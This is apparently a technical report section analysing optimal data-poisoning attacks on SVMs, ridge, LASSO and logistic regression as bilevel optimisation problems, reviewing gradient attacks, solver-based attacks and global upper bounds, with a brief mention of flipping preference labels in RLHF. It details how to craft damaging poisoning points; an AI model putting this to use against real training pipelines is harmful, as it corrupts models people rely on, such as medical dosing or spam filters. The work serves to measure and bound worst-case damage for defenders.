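The *implicit function theorem* justifies these steps. It requires the gradient of the training objective to be continuously differentiable and the objective's matrix of second derivatives, $\nabla^2_{ww} O_L$, to be invertible at the trained model. Ridge regression and logistic regression with a penalty on all the weights meet both conditions for every dataset.

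In the two-point example at $z = 0.2$, the second derivative with respect to $w$ is 2.08 and the mixed derivative is $4zw - 2 \approx -1.08$, so the slope $w$ changes with $z$ at the rate $1.08/2.08 \approx 0.52$. The clean loss changes with $w$ at the rate $2(w-1) \approx 0.31$. The hypergradient is the product of these two rates, about 0.16. Because it is positive, gradient ascent increases $z$ and moves away from the global maximum. The calculation is exact, but it describes the clean loss only near $z = 0.2$.

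For a large model, inverting the matrix would be too expensive. It is enough to solve the linear system $\nabla^2_{ww} O_L\, v = \nabla_w F$ once and multiply the result by the mixed derivatives. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, analyse methods that solve both the training problem and this linear system only approximately. They prove that, for a smooth and strongly convex training objective, their method reaches a point where the hypergradient is nearly zero, and they bound the number of training examples it has to process. They don't assume that the attacker's objective is well behaved, so they can't guarantee a global optimum. (They also tested whether to start each round of training from the previous round's weights. This helped in their poisoning experiment, although their own method, which starts afresh each time, remained competitive.)

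### Gradient attacks on classifiers

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied this idea to the SVM. The attacker adds one point with a fixed label and tries to maximise the hinge loss on a separate set of clean examples, the *validation set*.

The SVM has multipliers, so the calculation starts from its KKT conditions. Let $S$ be the set of examples with a margin of exactly 1. When the poisoning point moves slightly, these margins have to stay at 1, and the sum $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i$ has to stay at zero. Let $G_{ij} = y_i y_j x_i^\top x_j$, and let $\lambda_c$ be the multiplier of the poisoning point. Differentiating with respect to one of its features gives a linear system for the changes in the bias and the multipliers:

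$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_S^\top \\ y_S & G_{SS} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial b \\ \partial \lambda_S \end{bmatrix} = -\lambda_c \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \partial G_{Sc} \end{bmatrix}.$$

The right side is proportional to $\lambda_c$. If the poisoning point has a margin above 1, $\lambda_c$ is zero, so the gradient vanishes and the attack stops. Biggio and colleagues therefore start by copying a clean example and flipping its label, which usually puts the copy well on the wrong side of the boundary.

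The formula is valid only while every example stays in its current case (margin above 1, below 1 or exactly 1). Predicting how far the poisoning point can move before some example changes case is hard, and testing many step lengths would mean retraining the SVM for each. The algorithm therefore takes small steps of fixed length and retrains after each one.

With only two features, one can compare the result of such an attack with the whole loss surface. Biggio and colleagues trained an SVM for every position of the poisoning point in a square and plotted the resulting loss. On a linear SVM, the ascent ended in a corner of the permitted region. On an SVM with curved boundaries, it ended at a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which also happened to give the highest classification error in the square. Images with 784 pixels have too many dimensions for such a plot. In the handwritten-digit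 examples that Biggio and colleagues show, with one poisoning point among about 100 training examples, the ascent raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include the effect of the flipped label, so the ascent did far more damage than the flip alone. The ascent makes the image look more like its false label. For example, a 7 labelled as a 1 loses the slant of its lower stroke.

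Mei and Zhu extended the method from one point to the whole training set and from the SVM to a broad class of convex learners. Their algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the data and retraining. It applies the implicit function theorem to all the KKT equations, with the multipliers as additional unknowns. The matrix to invert has a row for each complementarity condition $\lambda_i g_i = 0$. If $\lambda_i$ and $g_i$ are both zero, every entry in that row is zero and the matrix has no inverse. These points are the corners described in the previous section, where the trained weights typically have a kink.

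In the wine experiment described earlier, Mei and Zhu obtained the target weights by relabelling each wine according to its alcohol content alone and training an SVM on the new labels. Their algorithm reached this target with an effort of 370, 28% less than the simple attack's 515. For the spam filter, the effort was 41% less (232 instead of 390).

These figures show that the simple attacks were wasteful, but not that 370 and 232 are the minimum. Mei and Zhu describe their SVM attack as a convex problem, in which case a local optimum would also be global. But the problem can't be convex for all data and targets. In the two-point SVM with $C = 1$, the weight is $1 + z$ for $z$ between $-1$ and 0, and it stays at 1 for $z$ between 0 and 1. If the target weight is 0, the attacker's risk is half the squared weight, so its slope drops from 1 to 0 at $z = 0$. The slope of a convex function never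 drops, and adding a smooth effort term doesn't remove the kink. (With $C = 1/2$ and a mirror image of each point in the opposite class, the same happens for an SVM with a bias.)

Their gradient formula for the SVM also treats the multipliers as constants, which is correct when no example has a margin of exactly 1. In the same example, however, the weight doesn't change for $z$ between 0 and 1, but the formula gives it the same rate of change as $z$. With 1,600 wines and 11 features, only a small share of the examples would normally lie exactly on the margin, so the error may have mattered little.

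### Gradient attacks on regression

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) extended gradient attacks to linear regression. The attacker can change both the features and the response of a poisoning point, all scaled between 0 and 1. The algorithm moves one point at a time along the hypergradient and retrains the model after each move.

They tested the attack on house prices, interest rates on loans and doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. At most, it raised the test error to 155.7 times that of the clean model. When poisoning points made up 20% of the warfarin training data, the predicted doses for half the patients changed by more than 139% under the LASSO, a linear regression that penalises the absolute values of the weights.

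The researchers also varied the starting points. They copied random training examples and replaced each response $y$ either by $1 - y$ or by $1 - y$ rounded to 0 or 1. For the LASSO on house prices, with 20% poisoning, the test errors were as follows:

| Starting responses | What the attack adjusts | Loss it maximises | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1-y$ | features | clean training data | 0.054 |
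| $1-y$, rounded | features | clean training data | 0.172 |
| $1-y$ | features and responses | clean training data | 0.052 |
| $1-y$, rounded | features and responses | clean training data | 0.172 |
| $1-y$ | features and responses | validation data | 0.369 |

In the first two rows the responses never change, so the attacker is solving two different problems. But the third and fourth rows are the same problem with different starting points, and the error is more than three times as high in one as in the other. The third row is even slightly worse for the attacker than the first, although being able to adjust the responses as well only adds to the attacker's options.

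We would expect this pattern if the ascent stops at different local optima, but it isn't proof, because the table gives the error on test data, while these attacks maximised the loss on clean training data. The house data have 275 features after encoding, so a model can fit the training set well and still do badly on new houses. The last row shows how much the choice of loss can matter.

A much cruder attack provides similar evidence. Jagielski and colleagues noticed that the most effective poisoning points tend to lie near the corners of the permitted region. They therefore drew random points with the same mean and covariance as the training data, rounded the features to 0 or 1, and gave each point whichever extreme response did more damage. This took a fraction of a second, whereas gradient ascent took several minutes on the house data. The optimised attacks were usually stronger, but for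 the LASSO on the loan data, the crude attack caused an error 11% higher than the best optimised attack did.

*The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) similarly reports that a fast heuristic matched bilevel attacks on linear classifiers, and sometimes beat them, as measured by the attacker's own objective. Where the heuristic did better, the bilevel attack can't have reached a global optimum.

Defence algorithms can also stop at local optima. Jagielski and colleagues propose a defence called TRIM, which fits a regression, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits to those points and repeats. They prove a bound on the damage for the best choice of points to keep, but TRIM is only guaranteed to find a local optimum. In their experiments, the error under attack still stayed within 1% of the clean model's.

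### Giving the single-level problem to a solver

The attacker can give the single-level problem to a general non-linear solver instead of computing hypergradients. Gradient ascent retrains the model after every step, so the weights always match the current data. A solver adjusts the data and the weights together, and may violate the stationarity equations along the way as long as they hold at the end. It can also move all the poisoning points at once.

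Şuvak and colleagues applied this approach to linear regression in *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*, and their attacks outperformed an earlier benchmark on two datasets. According to Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, these attacks were stronger than gradient descent attacks in almost all cases. The solver still finds only local optima, so in the two-point example it could return $z = 0.414$ as a valid answer.

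To reduce the risk of poor local optima, Şuvak and colleagues also tried adding the poisoning points in batches. The solver optimises the first batch, then treats it as fixed data while optimising the second, and so on. However, the first batch is optimal only without the others.

In the ridge regression example with clean data $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ and $\alpha = 1$, an attacker who places points one at a time misses the best pair. Suppose the attacker may add two points with the answer $-3$. The best position for a single point is $x \approx 4.63$. With that point fixed, the best position for the second is 3.05, and the clean loss is 11.1. If the attacker then moves the first point to 2.77, the clean loss rises to 11.9. The best pair has both points at 2.76, and its clean loss is only slightly higher. A point at 4.63 is too far out once a second point also pulls the line down.

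Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore changed the procedure so that all the poisoning points are in the training set from the start and the solver optimises one batch at a time while the others stay in place. If the new version of a batch doesn't increase the error, the algorithm restores the old one. They compared the two procedures on house prices and warfarin doses, with 300 training examples, poisoning rates from 4% to 20% and ten random splits of the data.

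Averaged over the splits, the new order raised the error by between 0.01% and 7.79%. The largest gains were on house prices, which have 35 numerical features. The warfarin data have only three, and there the gains were always below 1%. The improved attacks use only points that the older procedure could have chosen too, so the older attacks can't all have been globally optimal. As the ridge example shows, they may not even have been locally optimal. (A gain of 0.01% is too small to tell us much, since it could come from the solver's numerical tolerance.)

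The new procedure's advantage also grew as the penalty weakened. A weaker penalty lets the poisoning points move the weights further, so a good attack can differ more from a mediocre one.

#### Categories

A categorical feature, such as a house's neighbourhood, can't change gradually, so a hypergradient doesn't directly indicate which category to choose. Şuvak and colleagues tried treating categories as continuous quantities and rounding the result, but this brought no improvement, so they left each poisoning point's categories unchanged.

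Guedes-Ayala and colleagues use the trained weights to choose categories. After optimising the numerical features, their algorithm goes through the poisoning points one by one and constructs two alternatives for each. In one, every categorical feature takes the category with the largest weight, which pushes the predicted price as high as possible. In the other, each takes the category with the smallest weight. The algorithm picks the alternative whose prediction is further from the point's response, keeps it only if the attack improves, and refits the ridge regression before moving to the next point. It then optimises the numerical features again. Repeating this process after the first round brought no improvement.

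With all the features included, this raised the error on clean training data by 4.9% to 8.8% for house prices and by 0.9% to 4.2% for warfarin, compared with the method of Şuvak and colleagues. The increases on test data were similar. For house prices with a weaker penalty, the increases were much larger, at 22% to 36% on training data and 11% to 31% on test data. The computation took longer, but less than twice as long.

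The rule for choosing categories is a local search. It evaluates two combinations per point and accepts a change only if that change immediately improves the attack. It would therefore miss an attack that required changing the categories of two houses together if neither change helped on its own.

### Learners with kinks or constraints

The hypergradient formula assumes that the trained model changes smoothly with the data. Constraints on the learner or a kink in the loss can prevent this. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for intelligent transport systems (ITS), whose models often have to satisfy physical constraints.

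In their small example, the follower minimises $y$ subject to $y \ge x$ and $y \ge -x$, so the response is $y = |x|$. The leader maximises $x + 2y$ with $x$ between $-1$ and 1. At $x = 0$ the objective has no gradient, but it rises at rate 3 to the right and at rate 1 to the left. These one-sided slopes are called *semi-derivatives*. The method takes the steeper direction and reaches the global maximum at $x = 1$, where the value is 3. Semi-derivatives let the method move off the kink, but it can still stop at a local optimum. A leader who started at $x = -0.1$ would climb to the left and stop at $x = -1$, where the value is only 1.

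To compute a semi-derivative for a real learner, Wang and colleagues approximate the training problem near the current model by one with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Constraints with positive multipliers must stay tight, while tight constraints with zero multipliers may loosen. Solving this simpler problem gives how the model changes for each small change in the data. The method requires the gradients of the tight constraints to be linearly independent, so it does not apply to the trap at $z = 1$ in the previous section, where the SVM has three variables and four tight constraints.

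The method was tested on an SVM that predicts whether a car will change lanes from its sideways speed and the distance to the car in front. The attacker wanted the two features to have equal weights. The method achieved this by slightly changing four data points, whereas a gradient attack stopped after a few steps without reaching the target.

Wang and colleagues also prove that their method converges to any target model the attacker can reach, but the proof assumes that the attacker's objective is strongly convex in the data. This assumption removes the main difficulty, because a strongly convex function has no local optima other than the global one. They argue that it holds when the attacker minimises the squared distance to the target weights. That distance is strongly convex in the weights, but it need not be strongly convex in the data, because the weights depend on the data in a complicated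 way. The two-point SVM with a target weight of 0 is again a counterexample.

*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) instead smooths the training problem. A small quadratic penalty ensures the learner has a single best model, and a second modification rounds off the kinks. The hinge loss, for example, becomes a parabola on a short interval of margins just below 1. The algorithm computes hypergradients of the smoothed problem at several random points near the current one and combines them into a single direction. Near a kink this is safer than using one gradient, which may change abruptly a short distance away. The algorithm then reduces the smoothing towards zero.

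Solla and Royset also tested the algorithm on choosing the penalty strengths for a regression that combines the LASSO and ridge penalties. It took 4.4 seconds on average and reached a validation error of 7.46. When they rewrote the absolute values as inequality constraints, which doubled the number of variables, the same algorithm took 11.4 seconds and reached a higher error of 8.56. The two versions have the same best solution, so the form of the problem can affect where a local method ends up. Under suitable conditions, the algorithm converges to stationary points of the original problem, which may be local optima or not optima at all.

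### What random restarts can show

One remedy for local optima is to run the attack from many random starting points and keep the best result. This works well in the two-point example, where every negative start leads to the global maximum. A random start between $-1$ and 1 has an even chance of being negative, so the chance that ten random starts all miss the global maximum is less than one in a thousand.

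In general, if a share $p$ of the starting points leads to the best attack, the chance of missing it in $N$ independent runs is $(1-p)^N$. But $p$ is unknown and may be tiny. If each of 20 poisoned features had to start on the correct side of zero, as $z$ does, only about one random start in a million would succeed. After 1,000 runs without an improvement, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of starts lead to a better attack. A better attack could still exist, and an attacker who understands the structure of the problem may be able to find it without relying on random starts.

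The result also depends on how the attacker picks the starting points. If the attacker in the two-point example always starts with an exact copy of the clean point, $z = 1$, the slope is 1 and the clean loss and hypergradient are both zero, so the attack never moves, however often the attacker repeats it. Jagielski and colleagues tried many ways of choosing the starting features and found none much better than a random choice, while the starting responses seemed to make a large difference. A researcher who had varied only the features might have seen similar results in every run and wrongly concluded that no stronger attack existed.

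Restarts can still prove that an attack is not optimal by finding a better one. Every run also produces a feasible attack, so the best result is a lower bound on the damage that a worst-case attacker could do. A defender needs an upper bound, which local methods don't provide regardless of the number of restarts. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that, although their attacks are stronger than earlier ones, they don't know how close these attacks are to the optimum.

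## Can the worst attack be found or bounded?

A defender needs an upper limit on the damage any attack can do to judge how close a given attack is to the worst possible one. In a maximisation, the *primal bound* is the value of the best solution found so far, and the *dual bound* is a proven upper limit on the value of all solutions. The *gap* is the difference between them, given here as a percentage of the primal bound. If the gap is zero, the best attack found is a worst attack. If it is 20%, a worst attack does at most 20% more damage than the best one found.

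### What NP-hardness implies

In a bilevel linear problem, the objectives and constraints on both levels are linear. Robert Jeroslow proved in 1985 that even these problems are *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. A method that solved every bilevel linear problem quickly would also answer every question in NP quickly, and most computer scientists doubt such a method exists.

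*Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (Buchheim, 2023) gives a short explanation of why bilevel linear problems can be NP-hard. Suppose the leader chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the follower chooses the largest $y$ that satisfies $y \le x$ and $y \le 1 - x$, so $y = \min\{x, 1-x\}$. If the leader also requires $y = 0$, then $x$ must be 0 or 1. Bilevel linear problems can therefore express any linear problem with yes-or-no decisions, and many of those are NP-hard.

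The problem remains hard even when the leader controls only one variable. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) shows that the leader can encode a list of yes-or-no values in the digits of one number, which the follower's constraints then decode. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a local optimum with a single-variable leader.

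These results suggest that finding the worst poisoning attack may be hard, but they do not prove it. They cover followers with linear objectives, and none of the three learners in this report has one. Ridge regression also lacks the constraints that create the kink in $\min\{x, 1-x\}$. With one poisoning point and one feature, its response is given by a smooth formula, so we can use calculus to find the best attack. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case over all possible inputs, so the problem may be easy for a particular dataset.

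Two more recent results concern poisoning itself. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who changes training labels to make a linear classifier misclassify one chosen input. Deciding whether the attacker can succeed with fewer than a given number of changes is NP-complete. The proof uses the number of misclassified training examples instead of a convex loss, so it doesn't directly cover logistic regression or the SVM. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who flips human preference labels of the kind used to train language models. Each flip contributes a fixed vector, and the attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to a given total. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general.

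Some bilevel problems are harder still because even checking a proposed solution is difficult. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026), bilevel linear problems belong to a class one level above NP if all the variables must be whole numbers. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, show that bilevel problems with polynomial objectives are at least as hard as that class, and conclude that the lower level needs some form of regularity. A strongly convex training problem provides this regularity. To check a proposed attack on ridge regression, one trains the model and measures the damage. This works even if the attacker chooses categories, because the weights are still continuous.

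### Dividing up the possible attacks

Most global solvers use *spatial branch-and-bound*. They divide the possible attacks into regions and compute an upper bound on the value of any attack in each region. They discard any region whose bound is below the value of an attack they have already found, and divide the others further.

The ridge regression example from earlier sections is small enough to solve by hand. The attacker chooses a feature $x$ between 0 and 10, training gives the slope $w = (5-3x)/(6+x^2)$, and the clean loss is $5(w-1)^2$. The best attack is $x \approx 4.63$, which gives a clean loss of 8.77.

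Over the whole range of $x$, the numerator is at least $-25$ and the denominator is at least 6, so the slope can't be below $-4.17$ and the clean loss can't exceed 133. This ceiling is valid but very loose, because it combines the numerator at $x = 10$ with the denominator at $x = 0$. Treating the two halves of the range separately lowers it to 36, and using ten intervals of length 1 lowers it to 10.8. A solver that has found the attack at 4.63 can then discard everything below 2 and above 8. The gap between the ceiling and the loss from this attack is still 23%, even though the attack is optimal. Dividing the remaining intervals into pieces of length 0.1 reduces the gap to 1.7%.

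This works well with one feature. With 20 poisoned features, dividing each range into ten intervals would produce $10^{20}$ boxes, so a solver needs ceilings tight enough to discard large regions early. *Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with SCIP 8* (Bestuzheva, Chmiela and colleagues, 2023) describes how the open-source solver SCIP does this. SCIP uses interval calculations like the one above to narrow the ranges of the variables, and solves a *relaxation* of the problem in each region. A relaxation replaces difficult constraints with weaker, easier ones. It allows every true solution and some false ones, so its optimum is a valid ceiling.

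### McCormick envelopes

In the single-level problem, the difficult constraints are products such as a poisoned feature times a weight. Suppose $p = uv$, with $u$ between $\underline u$ and $\overline u$ and $v$ between $\underline v$ and $\overline v$. The differences $u - \underline u$ and $v - \underline v$ are both non-negative, and so is their product. Multiplying it out and writing $p$ for $uv$ gives the first of the following inequalities, and the other three pairs of limits give the rest:

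$$p \ge \underline u v + \underline v u - \underline u\,\underline v, \qquad p \ge \overline u v + \overline v u - \overline u\,\overline v,$$

$$p \le \overline u v + \underline v u - \overline u\,\underline v, \qquad p \le \underline u v + \overline v u - \underline u\,\overline v .$$

These linear inequalities form the *McCormick envelope*, named after a 1976 paper by Garth McCormick. They give the tightest convex relaxation of a product over a rectangle. *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains* (Göß, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a standard component of global solvers.

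For $u$ in $[0,1]$ and $v$ in $[-1,1]$, the inequalities are $p \ge -u$, $p \ge u + v - 1$, $p \le v - u + 1$ and $p \le u$. At $u = 0.5$ and $v = 0$, the true product is 0, but the relaxation allows any value from $-0.5$ to 0.5. A solver maximising the damage will pick whichever value in this range helps the attacker most.

If the solver splits the range of $v$ at 0, the envelope for each half is exact at $v = 0$. At $u = 0.5$ and $v = 0.25$, where the true product is 0.125, the permitted range shrinks from $[-0.25, 0.5]$ to $[0, 0.25]$. In general, the largest error is a quarter of the product of the two interval widths. As *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026) notes, the relaxation becomes exact when either interval shrinks to a point.

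For a product of three variables, a solver can apply the envelope twice, and the result depends on which two variables it multiplies first. The two-point least-squares example contains the term $z^2 w$, with $z$ between $-1$ and $1$ and a slope $w$ between $0$ and $2$. At $z = 0$ and $w = 1$, the true value is $0$. If the solver first relaxes $z^2$, using $z^2 \ge 0$, and then multiplies by $w$, the relaxation allows values from $0$ to $1$. If it starts with $zw$, the relaxation allows values from $-2$ to $2$. *Quantifying Double McCormick* (2015) works out the best grouping for nonnegative variables.

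Tighter relaxations are possible when other constraints rule out part of the rectangle. Göß and colleagues compute the best convex relaxation for regions with notches cut out of them. In their tests on a standard problem library, this reduced the total number of regions the solver had to examine, but solving times stayed about the same.

### Why the weights need limits

The attacker's features lie between 0 and 1 by assumption, but the training problem sets no explicit limits on the weights. If $u$ is a feature and $v$ a weight between $-R$ and $R$, the envelope at $u = 0.5$ and $v = 0$ allows any product from $-R/2$ to $R/2$. Without a finite $R$ it allows any number, so the solver can't get a useful ceiling from it. Branching alone doesn't fix this, because splitting an infinite range always leaves at least one infinite part. The main advice for models with products in *Optimality proof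 for MINLP*, a discussion on the support forum of the commercial solver Gurobi, is to give the variables tight limits.

Training limits the weights implicitly, since a finite number of poisoning points can pull a penalised model only so far. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues use this to derive explicit limits for ridge regression. Let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the singular values of the matrix of training examples, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. If the features are centred, so that each has a mean of zero, the trained weights satisfy

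$$\|w\|_2 \;\le\; \max_i \frac{s_i}{s_i^2 + \alpha}\; \|y - \bar y\|_2 ,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average response. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues replace the maximum with the value for a single singular value of the clean data. Their theorem specifies the largest one, while their proof uses the smallest.

Neither choice is always valid. The factor $s/(s^2+\alpha)$ peaks at $s = \sqrt\alpha$. For $\alpha = 1$, it is about 0.1 at $s = 0.1$ and $s = 10$ but 0.5 at $s = 1$, so for data with these three singular values, both versions of the limit are about five times too small. The proof works if the smallest singular value of the clean data is at least $\sqrt\alpha$, because the factor decreases above $\sqrt\alpha$ and adding poisoning points can't reduce the smallest singular value.

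Categorical features violate this condition. If a dataset has two, such as neighbourhood and building type, the neighbourhood columns add up to 1 in every row, and so do the building-type columns. The columns are therefore linearly dependent, so the smallest singular value is zero and the formula would require every weight to be zero.

The problem is easy to repair. The factor never exceeds $1/(2\sqrt\alpha)$, and if all responses lie between 0 and 1, then $\|y - \bar y\|_2$ is at most $\sqrt{n+q}/2$. This gives

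$$\|w\|_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{n+q}}{4\sqrt\alpha},$$

which is about 4.7 for 300 clean examples, 60 poisoning points and $\alpha = 1$. It also holds for features that aren't centred, as long as the model has an unpenalised bias, because the bias absorbs their means.

The published bounds on the bias hold only for centred features. With clean points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, a poisoning point at $(1,1)$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the trained bias is 0.09, but the theorem's lower bound is $1/3$.

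Limits that are too narrow may exclude the strongest attacks, and a solver could then report a weaker attack as optimal. Such limits don't invalidate the attacks that Guedes-Ayala and colleagues found with local methods, because those attacks are feasible whatever the limits are.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues also tried solving their single-level problem with Gurobi. It found a provably optimal attack only for toy versions with one poisoning point and at most two numerical and two categorical features. With up to three poisoning points, its solutions improved very slowly, and the early ones were no better than attacks from a local solver that left the categorical features unchanged. On datasets of the usual size, Gurobi could not get past the first relaxation, so they turned to the heuristics described in the previous section.

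Learners with constraints raise a similar issue. To express "either $a = 0$ or $b = 0$" for two non-negative quantities, a modeller can add a variable $z$ that must be 0 or 1 and require $a \le Mz$ and $b \le M(1-z)$. The constant $M$ must be at least as large as any value $a$ or $b$ can take at a solution. For the multipliers of an SVM, the constant $C$ from the training problem is large enough. For bilevel linear problems in general, Buchheim shows how to compute a valid $M$ in polynomial time, though it may be far larger than necessary. Checking whether a given smaller $M$ is valid is a hard problem.

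### A tighter relaxation for logistic regression

Costa and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far to bound a poisoning attack that changes features. As an earlier section described, they rewrite the stationarity condition of logistic regression so that products of two variables are the only source of non-convexity. The convex inequality that makes this possible comes from the *convex conjugate* of the loss $\log(1+e^\theta)$, the *softplus* function. The conjugate at $a$ is the largest value of $a\theta - \log(1+e^\theta)$ over all $\theta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = \sigma(\theta)$, the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, and substituting this back gives $a\log a + (1-a)\log(1-a)$.

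In the new formulation, the clean examples appear only in linear equations and convex functions, which a solver can relax accurately without branching. The variables $h_k = a^p_k x^p_k$ replace the poisoned features. Each poisoning point still contributes the product $a^p_k\theta^p_k$ and one product $w_j h_{kj}$ for each feature, including the constant feature. The experiments below have between 33 and about 16,000 of these products.

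The McCormick envelopes for these products need limits on the weights, which Costa and colleagues derive from the convexity of the loss. Let $F(w)$ be the total loss on all $n + q$ training examples, without the penalty. Stationarity says that $\nabla F(\hat w) = -2\alpha \hat w$ at the trained weights $\hat w$. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so comparing $\hat w$ with zero weights gives

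$$(n+q)\log 2 \;=\; F(0) \;\ge\; F(\hat w) + \nabla F(\hat w)^\top(0 - \hat w) \;=\; F(\hat w) + 2\alpha\|\hat w\|_2^2 .$$

Since losses can't be negative, $\|\hat w\|_2$ is at most $\sqrt{(n+q)\log 2/(2\alpha)}$. Costa and colleagues refine this bound slightly, then tighten the bounds on individual weights by solving a series of small convex problems.

The same inequality gives a ceiling on the damage without any search. The clean loss is part of $F(\hat w)$, so it can't exceed $(n+q)\log 2$. This is the loss of a model that assigns a probability of 50% to both classes for all $n+q$ examples. (The published ceiling subtracts a tiny correction.)

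### How much damage local attacks did

The experiments use eight datasets with between 214 and 4,601 observations. The tasks include diagnosing breast cancer, detecting forged banknotes, filtering spam and predicting whether the US stock market will rise. Each dataset was split into 30% for training and the rest for testing. The attacker added poisoning points equal to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the training set, with labels alternating between the two classes. The penalty was always $\alpha = 1$.

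Costa and colleagues first measured what an ordinary attacker could achieve. They ran a local solver on the direct single-level problem from five random starting points, kept the best attack, and repeated this for five random splits of the data. The average accuracy on test data fell on every dataset:

| Dataset | Drop in accuracy at 5% | Drop in accuracy at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.132 | 0.287 |
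| Spam | 0.260 | 0.267 |
| Colleges | 0.144 | 0.185 |
| Glass types | 0.015 | 0.171 |
| Breast cancer | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Radar signals | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Brand choice | 0.035 | 0.093 |
| Stock market | 0.012 | 0.003 |

The stock-market model had little accuracy to lose, because even the clean model was right only 51% of the time. On the college and spam data, the larger attacks left predictions with almost no correlation with the true classes. Running all five starts of an attack took less than a second on average, except on the spam data, where it took up to about 68 seconds.

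On the spam data, accuracy hardly changed after the first 5% of poisoning points, but the clean loss that the attacker was maximising rose from about 908 to 998. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary an example falls, whereas the loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

Differences between the datasets don't necessarily reflect how vulnerable each task is. Because the training objective sums the losses, a fixed $\alpha$ is a weaker penalty for a large dataset than for a small one. The attacker could also combine feature values in ways that never occur in real data.

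### What 128 global runs established

To look for the worst attack, Costa and colleagues ran SCIP on one split of each of the eight datasets. They tried the direct formulation and the new one, each with basic and with tightened limits, at four budgets. None of the 128 one-hour runs closed the gap.

The new formulation produced much lower upper bounds. The table shows the results for a 5% budget with tightened limits. All figures except the gap are losses on clean data.

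| Dataset | Best attack found | SCIP's ceiling, direct formulation | Ceiling without search | SCIP's ceiling, new formulation | Gap, new formulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 45.6 | 661.5 | 149.0 | 73.8 | 62.0% |
| Colleges | 102.5 | 867.1 | 170.5 | 126.1 | 23.1% |
| Brand choice | 150.4 | 967.9 | 233.6 | 180.4 | 19.9% |
| Banknotes | 210.0 | 607.3 | 300.1 | 248.8 | 18.5% |
| Radar signals | 52.9 | 373.2 | 76.9 | 62.5 | 18.3% |
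| Glass types | 33.4 | 63.7 | 46.4 | 36.4 | 9.0% |
| Spam | 913.0 | 6,728.7 | 1,004.4 | 967.4 | 6.0% |
| Stock market | 262.0 | 330.5 | 273.1 | 272.9 | 4.2% |

With the direct formulation, SCIP never improved on the ceiling from the one-line argument above. Costa and colleagues therefore use that ceiling to calculate the direct formulation's gaps, which range from 4.2% to 227% across all budgets. With the new formulation, SCIP found a tighter ceiling in every case, and the gaps range from 4.2% to 78.3%. The advantage generally shrank as the budget grew. In preliminary runs, Gurobi gave weaker ceilings than SCIP for both formulations.

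The new formulation was less reliable at finding attacks. With tightened limits, SCIP found a feasible attack in 24 of 32 cases, compared with all 32 for the direct formulation. A defender who wants both bounds would do best to get the attack from the direct formulation and the upper bound from the new one.

The tightened limits lowered the direct formulation's ceilings by about a factor of ten but hardly changed the new formulation's. They narrow the range of scores for the clean examples, which the new formulation already handles well, but do little to narrow it for the poisoning points. In the spam data, the score of a poisoning point may lie anywhere between about $-177$ and 177, and $a^p_k$ between 0 and 1. The envelope for their product allows values from $-88$ to 88 even where the true product is zero. Other constraints exclude some of these values, but a solver would have to split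 the ranges many times to remove the error, and there are up to 276 poisoning points.

A large gap can mean that a much stronger attack exists, or that the upper bound is far too high. In the breast-cancer data with a 5% budget, SCIP reduced the gap from 227% to 62% by lowering the upper bound, while the best attack found stayed the same. Most of the original gap was therefore due to a loose bound. The worst possible clean loss lies somewhere between 45.6 and 73.8.

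A small gap can also be less impressive than it looks. The stock-market data have the smallest gap because the clean model is barely better than guessing, which leaves little room between the bounds. Assigning a probability of 50% to every clean example gives a loss of about 260, the best attack gives 262, and the upper bound with 5% poisoning points is 273.

A little extra computation may lower the starting upper bound. The one-line argument compares the trained weights with zero weights, but any other fixed weights would also work, as long as the bound includes their penalty and the largest loss the poisoning points could cause at those weights. Choosing the weights that minimise this bound gives a min-max bound like the one Steinhardt and colleagues used. Apart from the tiny correction, it can't be worse than $(n+q)\log 2$, and it should be lower when the clean data are easy to classify.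 Costa and colleagues discuss that work but don't include such a bound in their experiments.

The ceilings also depend on numerical accuracy. Gurobi's *Question on global optimality certification for nonconvex MIQCP* explains that a solution reported as "optimal" is optimal only within set tolerances. Costa and colleagues restrict the $a_i$ to a range from slightly above 0 to slightly below 1 so that SCIP can evaluate the logarithms, and their tightened limits are accurate only up to the tolerance of another solver. However, a ceiling for their attacker also covers more realistic attackers, because theirs may use feature values that couldn't occur in practice, such as fractions of a whole-number medical score.

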